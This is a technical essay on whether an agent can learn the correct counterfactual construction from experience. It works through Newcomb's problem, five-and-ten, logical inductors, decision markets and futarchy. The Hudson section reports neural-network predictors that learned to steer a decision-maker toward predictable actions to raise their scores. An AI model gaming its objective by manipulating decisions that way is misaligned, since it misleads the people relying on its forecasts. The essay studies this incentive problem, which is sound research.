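# Learning which counterfactual construction is correct from experience

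## What it would mean to learn a counterfactual from experience

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions. In most versions, the agent estimates how well each action would turn out and takes the one with the best estimate. Its beliefs about the other actions are beliefs about counterfactuals, or what would have happened if it had acted otherwise, and it never sees those outcomes.

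A counterfactual construction is a rule that assigns an expected outcome to each available action, including the actions the agent will not take. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, treat rival decision theories as different ways of constructing these counterfactuals. On this view, two agents can have the same preferences and both maximise expected utility, yet choose differently because they expect different outcomes from the actions they do not take. It is not obvious that an agent unsure which construction is correct could find out by acting and observing what happens.

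### Two choices

The simplest test case is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill by an agent that cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, calls this the five-and-ten problem. The agent should clearly take the $10, and the puzzle is how an agent that knows a lot about itself reaches that conclusion. It might take the $5 because it believes the $10 would bring it nothing. It would then expect $5 and receive $5, so nothing it observed would be evidence against that belief.

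Newcomb's problem is harder, because people disagree about the right answer. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty otherwise.

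Suppose the agent takes only the opaque box and finds the million. What would it have received by taking both boxes? One answer is $1,001,000, because the million was already there and the other box visibly held $1,000. Another is that it would most probably have received $1,000, because the predictor would have predicted that choice and left the opaque box empty. Two agents could disagree about this while agreeing on the rules, the predictor's record and the contents of the box.

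### Three constructions and their numbers

Conditional expectation is the expected payoff given the information that an action is taken, computed from the agent's ordinary probabilities. If the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should maximise this quantity. Its critics object that an action can be evidence for an outcome without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where a toss that lands heads is evidence that the next toss will too but has no effect on it. In *Causal decision theory* (1988, a reprint of his 1981 article), the philosopher David Lewis complained that the evidential approach commends "an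 irrational policy of managing the news".

The construction from physical causation, which causal decision theory uses, holds fixed whatever the action does not cause. The predictor has made her prediction and left, so the agent assigns the same probability *q* to the box being full whichever way it chooses. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of a full box given one-boxing with the probability of the conditional "if I were to one-box, the box would be full", which here is just *q*. The expected payoff of two-boxing is then $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing at every value of *q*.

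Under logical dependence, the agent treats its decision as the output of a computation and asks what would follow if that computation had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one return 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure the other does too, and anyone who imagines the sum coming out differently would imagine it changing on both. So when the agent imagines two-boxing, it imagines that the predictor very probably foresaw this.

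| Construction | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Physical causation | $1,000,000 × *q* | $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 |
| Logical dependence | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The rows match in this problem but need not match in others. The smoking lesion problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking does no harm, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth 1,000,000. An agent using conditional expectation gives up smoking if the act raises its probability of having cancer by more than 0.1 percentage points. An agent using logical dependence smokes, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, does not model anyone's decision. Some defenders of the evidential view reply that an agent who knows its own urges already has this evidence of the lesion before it acts,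 so it can smoke too.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the contrast between physical and logical construction without a predictor. Two identical deterministic programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while a lone cooperator gets 0. The physical construction holds the other program's chance of cooperating fixed at *p*, so the expected value is 2*p* for cooperating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting. The logical construction requires both programs to give the same output, so the value is 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

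One-boxers in Newcomb's problem leave richer on average than two-boxers, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides already accept it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists reply that the problem is an odd case that rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a choice regardless of the reasoning behind it, so any agent can collect the reward by predictably taking one box. More data on winnings would not change either side's mind, because each round shows only what each agent won by the action it took.

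### Learning within a construction and learning between constructions

Causal decision theory already leaves room for learning of one kind. Lewis (1981), in *Causal decision theory*, had the agent spread its belief over dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the outcomes the agent cares about do or do not causally depend on what it does now. Writing K₁, K₂ and so on for the hypotheses, the expected utility of an action A is

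U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · u(Kᵢ and A).

Brian Skyrms's version from the same period starts with the factors the agent cannot influence. For each possible combination of those factors, it averages over the factors the agent can influence, then weights the result by the probability of that combination.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, state the two dependency hypotheses for Newcomb's problem. Under K₁ the opaque box is empty, so one-boxing would bring $0 and two-boxing $1,000. Under K₂ the box is full, so one-boxing would bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. An agent can learn a lot about which hypothesis holds, for instance from a friend who watched the predictor at work. But this information doesn't affect the choice, because two-boxing brings $1,000 more under both hypotheses.

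That list omits the pattern an advocate of one-boxing has in mind, which is roughly "one-boxing would bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000". Read as a dependency hypothesis, the pattern would mean that today's choice causes yesterday's prediction. Listwa (2018) points out in *The Faulty Signal Problem* that Lewis allowed that backward causation is possible, but nobody in this dispute thinks Newcomb's predictor is a case of it. The advocate of logical dependence roughly accepts the pattern but denies the causation. An agent that updates only over K₁ and K₂ cannot arrive at that view, however much evidence it sees. It would have to be uncertain about which counterfactual construction is correct.

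Even slight uncertainty about which construction is correct can change an agent's decision. Suppose an agent gives weight *w* to logical dependence and 1 − *w* to physical causation, and averages the expected payoffs. One-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing under the first construction and $1,000 less under the second, so the agent one-boxes once *w* exceeds 1/980, about a tenth of one percent. Averaging is a debatable way to handle the uncertainty, but if something like it is right, it matters a great deal whether observation can change *w*.

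### What an observation can refute

The proposals for learning between constructions have a common outline. The agent starts with several candidates and a prior, some initial weighting of them. Each candidate yields a prediction of the payoff of whatever action the agent takes. The agent acts, observes the payoff, and shifts weight towards the candidates that predicted it better. In Bayesian terms, for candidates H₁ and H₂, an action *a* and a payoff *r*,

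P(H₁ | *a*, *r*) / P(H₂ | *a*, *r*) = [P(*r* | H₁, *a*) / P(*r* | H₂, *a*)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)],

provided that the choice of *a* is not itself evidence for either one. If both candidates gave *r* the same probability, the bracket equals 1 and the weights stay where they were, no matter how wildly the candidates disagree about the other actions.

The five-and-ten problem illustrates this outline. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.1 to the sensible candidate ("the $5 pays 5, the $10 pays 10") and 0.9 to a foolish one ("the $5 pays 5, the $10 pays 0"). Its expected payoff from the $10 is 1, so it takes the $5. Both candidates predicted that payoff, so the odds remain nine to one, and the agent can repeat this choice forever. Taking the $10 once would show which candidate is right. An agent that looks ahead has a reason to do so if there are ten or more rounds to play, because the chance of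 collecting $10 a round from then on outweighs the probable loss of $5 now. Taking an action that does not currently look best, in order to observe its outcome, is called exploration.

Why does one look suffice? Because there is a constraint that any candidate has to meet, whatever else it implies. Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, writes C(A|B) for the statement that A would be the case if B were, and lays down the axiom

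C(A|B) and B imply A.

Demski treats C(A|B), where B is an action, as a basic counterfactual, a separate statement that keeps its own probability even after the agent has done something else. Under his axiom, if the agent does take the action, the counterfactual must match what happened. A belief that taking the $10 would pay nothing can therefore be refuted, because the agent can take the $10 whenever it likes. The axiom is part of a deliberately permissive theory, which places few other demands on what an agent may believe. Demski sets up the theory to argue that it permits too much.

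Philosophers call this principle centering. On Stalnaker's account, "if B were the case, A would be" is true when A holds in the nearest possible world where B holds. If B is the case, that world is the actual one, since no world is more like ours than ours is. Chance complicates this slightly. Listwa reports that Lewis kept centering for counterfactuals but gave it up for the related operation of shifting probability onto the nearest worlds, so that a coin that landed heads when tossed might still have landed tails. For an agent that compares expected payoffs, a toss of heads therefore refutes a candidate that ruled heads out, but not one that gave heads an even chance.

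Sandgren and Williamson give an example of a counterfactual belief that an agent can keep only by not testing it. Simone may bet on a proposition H about the past, to which she gives probability 0.99. She wins a car, worth 10,000 to her, if H is true and loses 10 if it is false. She also knows that H and the laws of nature together guarantee that she will not bet. Standard causal reasoning values the bet at 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10, or 9,899.9. Yet if she bets, H must be false, and she loses. She can therefore go on believing that betting would win her a car only as long as she declines to bet. Sandgren and Williamson propose a modified causal theory, a fourth candidate alongside the three above, which gives no weight to outcomes the agent is certain would break the laws of nature. It values the bet at −10.

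The axiom imposes no constraint when B is false. Candidates can therefore agree about every action the agent takes and differ by any amount about the actions it doesn't take. In Newcomb's problem, the physical and logical hypotheses can come very close to doing this, even in repeated play. Experience can test a candidate's prediction about an action the agent didn't take today only if the agent takes that action on another day and the two days are alike in the relevant respects.

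### Agents that can work out their own choice

The Bayesian outline assumes that the reasoner is certain of every logical truth. Probability theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it. Every logical truth follows from "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect Bayesian is certain of them all, including the output of any program it knows in full. An agent that knows its own program in full is therefore certain of its choice before making it. If it is certain to take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is zero, and the expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is zero divided by zero.

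A logical inductor is a model of a reasoner without that omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes the inductor's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. A theorem prover, called the "deductive process", keeps adding to a list of proved statements, and the inductor should assign accurate prices to statements before the prover reaches them. For instance, it should learn to price "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at about 10 cents for large *n* if there is no quick way to compute the digit.

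A trader is a betting strategy that responds to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell, and it gains influence over prices when its bets pay off. In their shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) define a trader as exploiting the market if the possible value of its holdings, given what the prover has established so far, grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. They prove that such markets exist and can be computed. Each price in such a market must also converge, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever.

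A market is attractive for learning between constructions because different traders can bet according to different constructions, and their profits determine how the market updates. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that their algorithm is not designed for making decisions, so an agent also needs a rule for turning prices into actions. They also warn that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The market doesn't permanently remove the division by zero either, because prices stay strictly between 0 and 1 in the limit only for statements that the background theory can neither prove nor refute, and the prover eventually settles what a program chooses.

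Self-knowledge can also cause a worse problem than an undefined ratio. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that faces the five-and-ten problem and knows its own code and the code of its world. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the sentence "if the program takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0." If S had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5. The first half of S would then be true. The second half would be true too, because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The program can formalize this argument, so it can prove that if S is provable then S is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about a sentence can prove the sentence. So S is provable, and given enough time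 to search, the program takes the $5.

Adding some uncertainty about the choice makes the ratio well defined but doesn't make it sensible. An agent might be nearly sure of taking the worse action, and expect to take the better one only if a cosmic ray scrambles its circuits. Soares and Fallenstein observe that such an agent, on learning that it had taken the better action, would pay a large sum to have itself reset. Its conditional expectation for that action is therefore an estimate of what happens when its circuits are scrambled.

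Demski and Garrabrant call beliefs like these spurious counterfactuals. The belief makes an action look bad, so the agent avoids it and never makes the observation that would have corrected the belief. A logical inductor can have the same problem, since a trader can sustain a false belief about the $10 while losing little or no money if its bets are settled only when the agent takes the $10.

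## Bets on every action, settled only for the action taken

The most direct way for a market to learn counterfactuals is to have traders bet on them separately for each action the agent might take. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen developed such a scheme for logical inductors, crediting the ideas partly to Scott Garrabrant. Each trader receives a possible action as an extra input and bets on what the world will be like if the agent takes it. In Newcomb's problem, one trader might give the bet that the box is full the same price for both actions, as the construction from physical causation recommends, while another might price it high for one-boxing and low for two-boxing.

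### One belief state per action

The scheme has a series of agents, one per day, and each chooses a single action without observing anything first. A belief state assigns probabilities to the ways the world could be, each written as a string of bits σ. The market produces one belief state per action, and the agent of day *n* takes the action

aₙ = argmaxₐ Σ_σ Pₙ[a](σ) · Uₙ(σ),

where Pₙ[a] is the belief state for action *a* and Uₙ(σ) is the utility of σ. This is an expected utility for each action, but the probabilities come from a market about that action alone.

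The procedure that produces the belief states is recursive. On day *n* it does the following:

1. For each earlier day *i*, run the same procedure to recover that day's belief states.
2. From these, work out aᵢ, the action that day's agent took.
3. Copy Pᵢ[aᵢ], the belief state for that action, into a history, and leave out the belief states for all the other actions.
4. For each action available today, give it to every trader, collect their orders, and find prices at which the traders' combined orders can gain almost nothing. These prices are Pₙ[a].

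On day 1 the history is empty, so only step 4 applies. On day 2 the procedure reconstructs day 1, finds (say) that the agent took the $5, and keeps only the prices for the $5. On day 3 it reconstructs both earlier days. Following the procedure literally doubles the work every day, though storing old results would avoid that.

Traders gain and lose influence in step 4. To set prices, the market replays each trader's past orders to calculate how much the trader can still afford to bet. It replays only the orders for actions that past agents took, so a trader's accounts are the same whether its predictions about the other actions were nonsense or perfect.

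An advantage over conditional expectation is that the scheme never divides by the probability of an action. The action is an input, so the market can price the consequences of an action the agent is certain not to take. Benson-Tilsen states that the sequence of belief states for the actions taken, P₁[a₁], P₂[a₂] and so on, is a logical inductor, measured against efficient traders who can see which actions the agents took. The scheme offers no such guarantee for the belief states for actions not taken, which the agent also needs in order to choose. He warns that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" and offers it as a baseline.

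### A trader that never has to pay

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) showed how this failure can last forever. His version uses an ordinary logical inductor with conditional contracts, which are bets that the market refunds if their condition does not occur.

Such contracts can be built from simpler ones. Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed using these prices to guide decisions, gives an example in his slides *Conditional Markets*. One asset pays $1 if troops move, and another pays $1 if troops move and there is a war. Someone who trades 0.3 units of the first for one unit of the second is betting on war at 30%, given that the troops move. If the troops stay where they are, both assets are worthless, so neither side gains or loses anything.

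Garrabrant's agent faces the five-and-ten problem every round. Its utility is the money divided by ten, so the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. It takes the $5 if the market's expected utility for the $5 is higher, and otherwise takes the $10. One trader starts with most of the wealth and uses it to keep the price for the $5 near 0.5, which is accurate, and the price for the $10 near 0.

Suppose a contract pays $1 per unit of utility, and the market refunds it if the agent takes the other action. A trader called the pessimist has $90 and prices the $10 action too low. A realist, who values that action correctly, has $10 and spends it all on contracts for the action. At 10 cents each, the realist gets 100 contracts. The pessimist sells them and sets aside its own $90 plus the $10 it received, because the contracts could cost it $100. It couldn't hold the price any lower, because the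 realist could then buy more contracts than the pessimist could cover. The traders agree on the value of the $5 action, so that contract trades at 50 cents.

The agent compares 0.50 with 0.10 and takes the $5. The market then cancels every contract on the $10 and returns the money.

| Round | Price for the $5 | Price for the $10 | Agent takes | Pessimist afterwards | Realist afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
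| 1 | 50¢ | 10¢ | $5 | $90 | $10 |
| 2 | 50¢ | 10¢ | $5 | $90 | $10 |
| 3 | 50¢ | 10¢ | $5 | $90 | $10 |
| 3, if the agent had taken the $10 | 50¢ | 10¢ | $10 | $0 | $100 |

A single round of taking the $10 would bankrupt the pessimist. In this example the price of the $10 contract equals the realist's share of the total wealth, so the realist would need half the money to change the agent's choice. It can't gain that share, because it disagrees with the pessimist only about a bet that is never settled. The market still counts as a logical inductor, because the realist can't exploit it.

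More rounds of the same kind don't help, because both traders already price the $5 correctly. If a third trader misjudged the $5, it would lose money to both of them. After a thousand rounds the market may price the $5 precisely, but the price of the $10 still depends on how much money each trader started with. The usual fix is to make the agent explore at random occasionally.

A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested a simpler fix, adding wealthy traders who bet that every action has at least some small probability. This might raise the market's probability that the agent will take the $10, but it doesn't make the agent take it. Another commenter pointed out that the refund depends on what the agent does, so the pessimist loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10.

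The rich and stubborn trader is a worst case and may not be realistic. One reply in the same thread conceded that researchers often resort to such cases because the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely. The construction shows that some logical inductors fail in this way, but not how many do, so the definition of a logical inductor does not by itself guarantee that the agent learns to take the $10.

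### When a proof can replace the observation

Other commenters replied that proofs can solve the problem in the toy example. The payoff rule is a simple formula, so a theorem prover soon establishes that if the agent takes the $10, its utility is 1. Suppose the market must give probability 1 to everything already proved and respect the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". Then "the agent takes the $10 and its utility is not 1" has probability zero. As long as taking the $10 has positive probability, its conditional expected utility is exactly 1, no matter how much money the pessimist has.

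The commenter who spelled this out added that logical inductors are meant for harder problems, where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what an action will pay and has to generalise from past cases. For example, an envelope might replace the $10 bill, with contents that depend on a calculation too long for the agent to run. A record of opened envelopes might reveal a pattern, but an agent that always takes the $5 has no such record. No proof constrains the envelope's price, so the pessimist can hold it down as before.

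### Paying people to forecast rejected options

Decision markets apply the same refund rule to human traders. An organisation opens a set of conditional contracts for each option, chooses the option with the best forecast, and cancels the contracts on the rest. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a project manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the true figures are 70% for A and 80% for B. If she reports this, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing for her information about A. If she instead reports 70% for A and pushes B's figure below that, the manager hires A and she gets paid for improving A's forecast.

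Suppose the market pays $1,000 times the reduction in squared error, counting "on time" as 1 and "late" as 0. If the manager hires A, the expert expects to earn $1,000 × (0.7 − 0.6)² = $10 from moving A from 60% to 70%. She therefore expects to earn $10 by lying and nothing by reporting honestly.

Chen and colleagues prove that payments can make honesty about every option strictly the best policy if and only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen. They assume that experts care only about their expected payment and consider one forecast at a time. For the "if" half, they take a scoring rule *s* that rewards honesty in ordinary forecasting and divide the payment by *d*ₐ, the probability with which the decision-maker chose action *a*. The expected payment for a set of forecasts P is then

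Σₐ *d*ₐ · (1/*d*ₐ) · E[*s*(Pₐ)] = Σₐ E[*s*(Pₐ)].

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the decision. Suppose the manager hires the better-looking developer with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. If the expert is honest, the manager hires A one time in twenty but multiplies the payment by 20, so the expert expects 0.05 × 20 × $10 = $10. If she lies and puts B at 65%, she still expects $10 from her forecast about A. But the manager still hires B one time in twenty, and the lie about B costs her 0.05 × 20 × $22.50 = $22.50 on average, so she expects to lose $12.50 overall.

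The "only if" half uses two experts who disagree only about an option that has no chance of being chosen. Their beliefs about that option don't affect their expected payments, so a given report has the same expected payment for both. One of their two honest reports must therefore pay at least as well in expectation as the other, and the expert who doesn't believe it loses nothing by submitting it. This argument applies directly to the pessimist and the realist, who disagree only about the $10.

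The remedy is expensive because the payments grow as the probabilities shrink. If the manager hires A on the one-in-twenty chance, the expert receives $1,400 if A finishes on time and owes $2,600 if A is late. At a one-in-a-thousand chance, the payment for A finishing on time would be $70,000. The possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a decision-maker with a fixed budget must accept some minimum chance of choosing a bad option. The manager must also really be willing to hire the slower developer if the draw selects that developer, which Chen and colleagues say is "simply not credible behavior".

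### The dispute over conditional prices

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025) started an argument about whether refunded prices measure the effect of an action at all. The post criticized futarchy, Hanson's proposal that voters choose a society's goals and conditional markets choose its policies. Dynomight objects that a conditional price reflects what people would conclude on learning that a decision had been made, including whatever the decision reveals about other things. For instance, if Tesla's chair fired Elon Musk, that might show that she hated him and would go on to harm the company. The price given a firing could then be low even if the firing itself helped. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had made the general point in 2015.

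Dynomight argues that letting the market decide doesn't remove the problem. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and traders put its chance of heads at 59%. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund bets on the other coin. Coin A is the slightly better choice. But if other traders are likely to discover which kind of coin B is, a bet on B is attractive, because the bet wins if B always lands heads and is refunded if B always lands tails and its price collapses.

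Bolton Bailey ran a version of this on the forecasting site Manifold and announced that he would reveal coin B's nature a day before the market closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders bid coin B up to 90%, but it treats the case as avoidable and compares it to gerrymandering in a republic. The article also describes a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors in which traders chose their moves by conditional market and won 4–3, though random moves would win such a match half the time.

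Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the prices in such cases are badly biased, but blames the order of events: traders set prices, new information arrives, and only then does someone decide. In Bailey's market the prices were sound by the close, because the information had come out by then. Dynomight's harder case leaves the closing time to chance. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes at once and an equal chance that the organisers reveal coin B. Before either happens, a fair price *x* for coin B satisfies

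½(0.59 − *x*) + ½ · 0.59(1 − *x*) = 0,

which gives about 74 cents, provided that traders expect B to stay ahead of A until then. If the market closes first, the organisers flip the worse coin. Hanson's answer is to hold a fresh market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option. In *Decision Selection Bias* he also recommends letting decision-makers trade on what they know, and sometimes randomly dropping a change that the market has accepted.

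Nate Soares argued in the comments on Dynomight's post that the bias mostly affects options that are not about to win. Suppose a trader pushes a contract into first place without knowing anything special about the coin. She can't take the high price as a sign that someone else has good news, because the price is high only because of her own bid. If this is right, a market could misprice the losing options and still choose the best one. Soares allowed for an exception, a rich manipulator whom better-informed traders cannot bankrupt because the counterfactual bets never settle. Garrabrant's pessimist is such a manipulator. In Garrabrant's construction, no information arrives late and the agent acts directly on the prices, so Hanson's advice about timing would not help the agent.

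A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, claims that the bias can arise even when nothing outside the market distorts the decision. Its example is a costly bronze bull in Times Square. If traders think that a market would approve the bull only in good times, approval becomes a sign of prosperity, and welfare given approval looks higher than welfare given rejection. Suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, which are equally likely, and the bull costs 1. If approval happens in 80% of good times and 20% of bad ones, expected welfare is 89 given approval and 60 given rejection. The gap is 29, although the bull's true effect is −1, and deciding 5% of cases by coin flip narrows the gap only to 27.5. The argument's weak point is that it needs approval to stay informative. If the market approved every bull, approval would not be evidence of good times, and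 the advantage would disappear.

The essay also considers settling bets only in the cases decided at random and refunding the rest, while decision-makers keep using the prices. If 1% of cases are random and officials follow the higher price in 80% of the others, a contractor could profitably risk about 160 times the value of a contract to inflate its own price, because it would lose that money in only 0.5% of cases. This is the pessimist's trade with a small risk added. But the calculation omits the scaling that Chen and colleagues require. If the market multiplied the contractor's losses by the inverse of the probability that the bet settles, a false price would cost as much on average as in a market that always settled.

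### Competition in place of randomisation

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, claims that a decision-maker can identify and take the best action without randomising, by making two or more predictors compete. Hudson begins with an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a single predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The decision-maker wants success, and action 1 succeeds half the time and action 2 a quarter of the time. If the predictor is honest, the decision-maker takes action 1 and the predictor's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the predictor says that action 1 succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker takes action 2. Action 2's outcome is easier to predict because it usually fails, so the expected score rises to −0.56.

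Under Hudson's zero-sum rule, each predictor receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

Sᵢ = *s*(pᵢ,ₐ) − (average of *s*(pⱼ,ₐ) over the other predictors *j*).

A predictor now gains nothing by steering the decision towards a predictable action, because doing so raises the others' scores too. Hudson combines this with an "optimistic" decision rule, under which the decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action whose forecast is best. If one of two predictors tells the same lie about action 1, the other still says 50% and the decision-maker still takes action 1. The liar's expected score is −0.92 against its rival's −0.69, a net loss of about 0.22. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and every predictor is honest about it. Any scoring rule that achieves this and treats all actions,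 outcomes and predictors alike must be zero-sum.

In the five-and-ten problem, this would remove the pessimist's advantage. If both predictors said that the $10 pays nothing, either could outscore the other by reporting the true payoff, because the optimistic rule would then take the $10. But the proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, which isn't the case for an agent that is still learning. If all its predictors believe that the $10 pays nothing, none has a reason to predict otherwise, and the agent keeps taking the $5.

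The result is compatible with the theorem of Chen and colleagues because it guarantees less. Their theorem requires a strict incentive for honesty about every action, while Hudson's basic rule gives only a weak one for untaken actions, since forecasts about them do not affect the score. Some large errors about these actions are still risky, because a rival can overpraise the misjudged action, get it chosen and win the comparison. In a stricter variant, the decision-maker must take an action that the predictors disagree about whenever there is one. If the predictors are perfectly informed, honesty about every action is then strictly best, but slight noise in the forecasts makes the choice effectively random. Hudson's compromise is to randomise only among actions that the decision-maker would accept anyway, which gives a strict incentive for honesty about those actions and excludes catastrophic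 ones.

Hudson also trained neural networks as predictors in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on their own accuracy learned to steer the decision towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions fell after an early rise, while networks trained on the zero-sum objective kept improving. These results support the claim about manipulation, but they are weak evidence that competition can replace exploration, because the simulated decision-maker chose at random, with better-looking actions more likely, so every action had some chance of being tried. In a robustness check, the decision-maker chose only among actions with above-median expected utility. The results showed no major change, but several actions could still be chosen.

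One could adapt the idea to a logical inductor by splitting each trader into two with the same knowledge and making their joint earnings zero-sum. Neither trader could then profit by steering the agent towards outcomes that are easy to predict. But while the agent keeps taking the $5, no bet on the $10 pays out for either trader, so the price of those bets stays where earlier trading left it.

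## Two causal hypotheses in a repeated Newcomb problem

In a repeated Newcomb problem, an agent can take both actions many times and still not learn which construction is correct, whereas in the five-and-ten problem the agent fails to learn because it never takes the $10. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* works through such a Newcomb problem with a logical inductor. Some traders bet according to physical causation and others according to logical dependence, and all of them see every payoff.

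The small box always holds $1. The big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent plays many rounds, and the values below count only the money from the current one. Let *p* be the market's probability that the agent will one-box this round. Since the predictor is perfect, *p* is also the probability that the big box holds $10.

Under the physical causality hypothesis, the choice does not affect what is in the big box, so one-boxing is worth 10*p* and two-boxing is worth 1 + 10*p*. Under the logical causality hypothesis, a different choice would have meant a different prediction, so one-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing is worth 1, whatever *p* is.

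| *p* | One-boxing, physical | One-boxing, logical | Two-boxing, physical | Two-boxing, logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0.10 | $10 | $1.10 | $1 |
| 0.5 | $5 | $10 | $6 | $1 |
| 0.99 | $9.90 | $10 | $10.90 | $1 |

At *p* = 0.01 the agent will almost certainly two-box, and the two values for two-boxing are only 10 cents apart. The values for one-boxing are $9.90 apart, but the agent probably won't one-box. At *p* = 0.99 the reverse is true. In general the gap is 10(1 − *p*) for one-boxing and 10*p* for two-boxing, so an agent that can predict its own choice learns very little from the payoff.

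The choice is hard to predict only when both actions look about equally good. If the market gives weight *w* to the logical hypothesis and averages the values, one-boxing is better by 9*w* − (1 − *w*) = 10*w* − 1, which is zero when *w* is one tenth. Below that weight, the agent's only reason to one-box is to experiment. Demski considers a market dominated by the physical hypothesis, in which the information from one-boxing looks valuable enough for later rounds to make up for the dollar the agent expects to lose now. The traders then can't tell which action the agent will take.

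### One round under two settlement rules

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the physical traders hold nearly all the money, so the market prices one-boxing at $5 and two-boxing at $6. To a logical trader, one-boxing is underpriced and two-boxing is overpriced, so it buys one contract on one-boxing and sells one on two-boxing. The agent then one-boxes and finds $10.

If these are conditional contracts, the market cancels the one on two-boxing. The other pays $10, so the logical trader gains $5. If the agent had two-boxed, it would have found $1, and the trader would have gained $5 on the contract it sold for $6. The logical trader profits whichever action the agent takes, so it gains influence while the physical traders lose it. Its average profit per round is 20*p*(1 − *p*), which falls from $5 at *p* = 0.5 to about 20 cents at *p* = 0.01 as the agent becomes more predictable.

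Basic counterfactuals give a different result because the market doesn't cancel any contracts, so both statements keep a price after the agent has acted. The price of one-boxing has to move to $10, since a counterfactual about the action taken must match what happened. The physical traders have learned that the big box was full, so they think two-boxing would have brought $11. They hold nearly all the money, so the price of two-boxing rises from $6 to $11. The logical trader loses $5 on that contract, which fully offsets its gain on the other one.

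The same thing happens if the agent two-boxes. The price of two-boxing falls to $1, which earns the logical trader $5, but the physical traders conclude that the big box was empty, so the price of one-boxing falls from $5 to $0. Demski concludes that logical traders don't appear able to profit, because no observation corrects the price of the action the agent did not take.

This is probably because, at the physical hypothesis's prices, the contract on one-boxing is a fair bet on which action the agent will take. It costs 10*p* and is worth $10 if the agent one-boxes and nothing if it doesn't. The contract on two-boxing is the same bet plus a fixed dollar. A logical trader could make money on either contract by predicting the agent's choice better than the market does, but its view about counterfactuals doesn't help it do that.

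### What the physical hypothesis predicts

A Bayesian agent would compare the probabilities the two hypotheses gave to the payoff the agent received, given the action it took. If the predictor is perfect under both hypotheses, both give probability 1 to finding $10 after one-boxing and probability 1 to finding $1 after two-boxing. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the agent's weights on the hypotheses don't change, however many rounds it plays. Making the predictor 99% accurate doesn't help, because both hypotheses then give probability 0.99 to the payoff that follows a correct prediction.

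It may seem odd that someone can be certain of finding $10 after one-boxing and still value one-boxing at $5. The philosopher Fusco writes the causal and evidential values of an action A as

CEU(A) = Σ_S P_A(S) · V(A and S)

EEU(A) = Σ_S P(S | A) · V(A and S)

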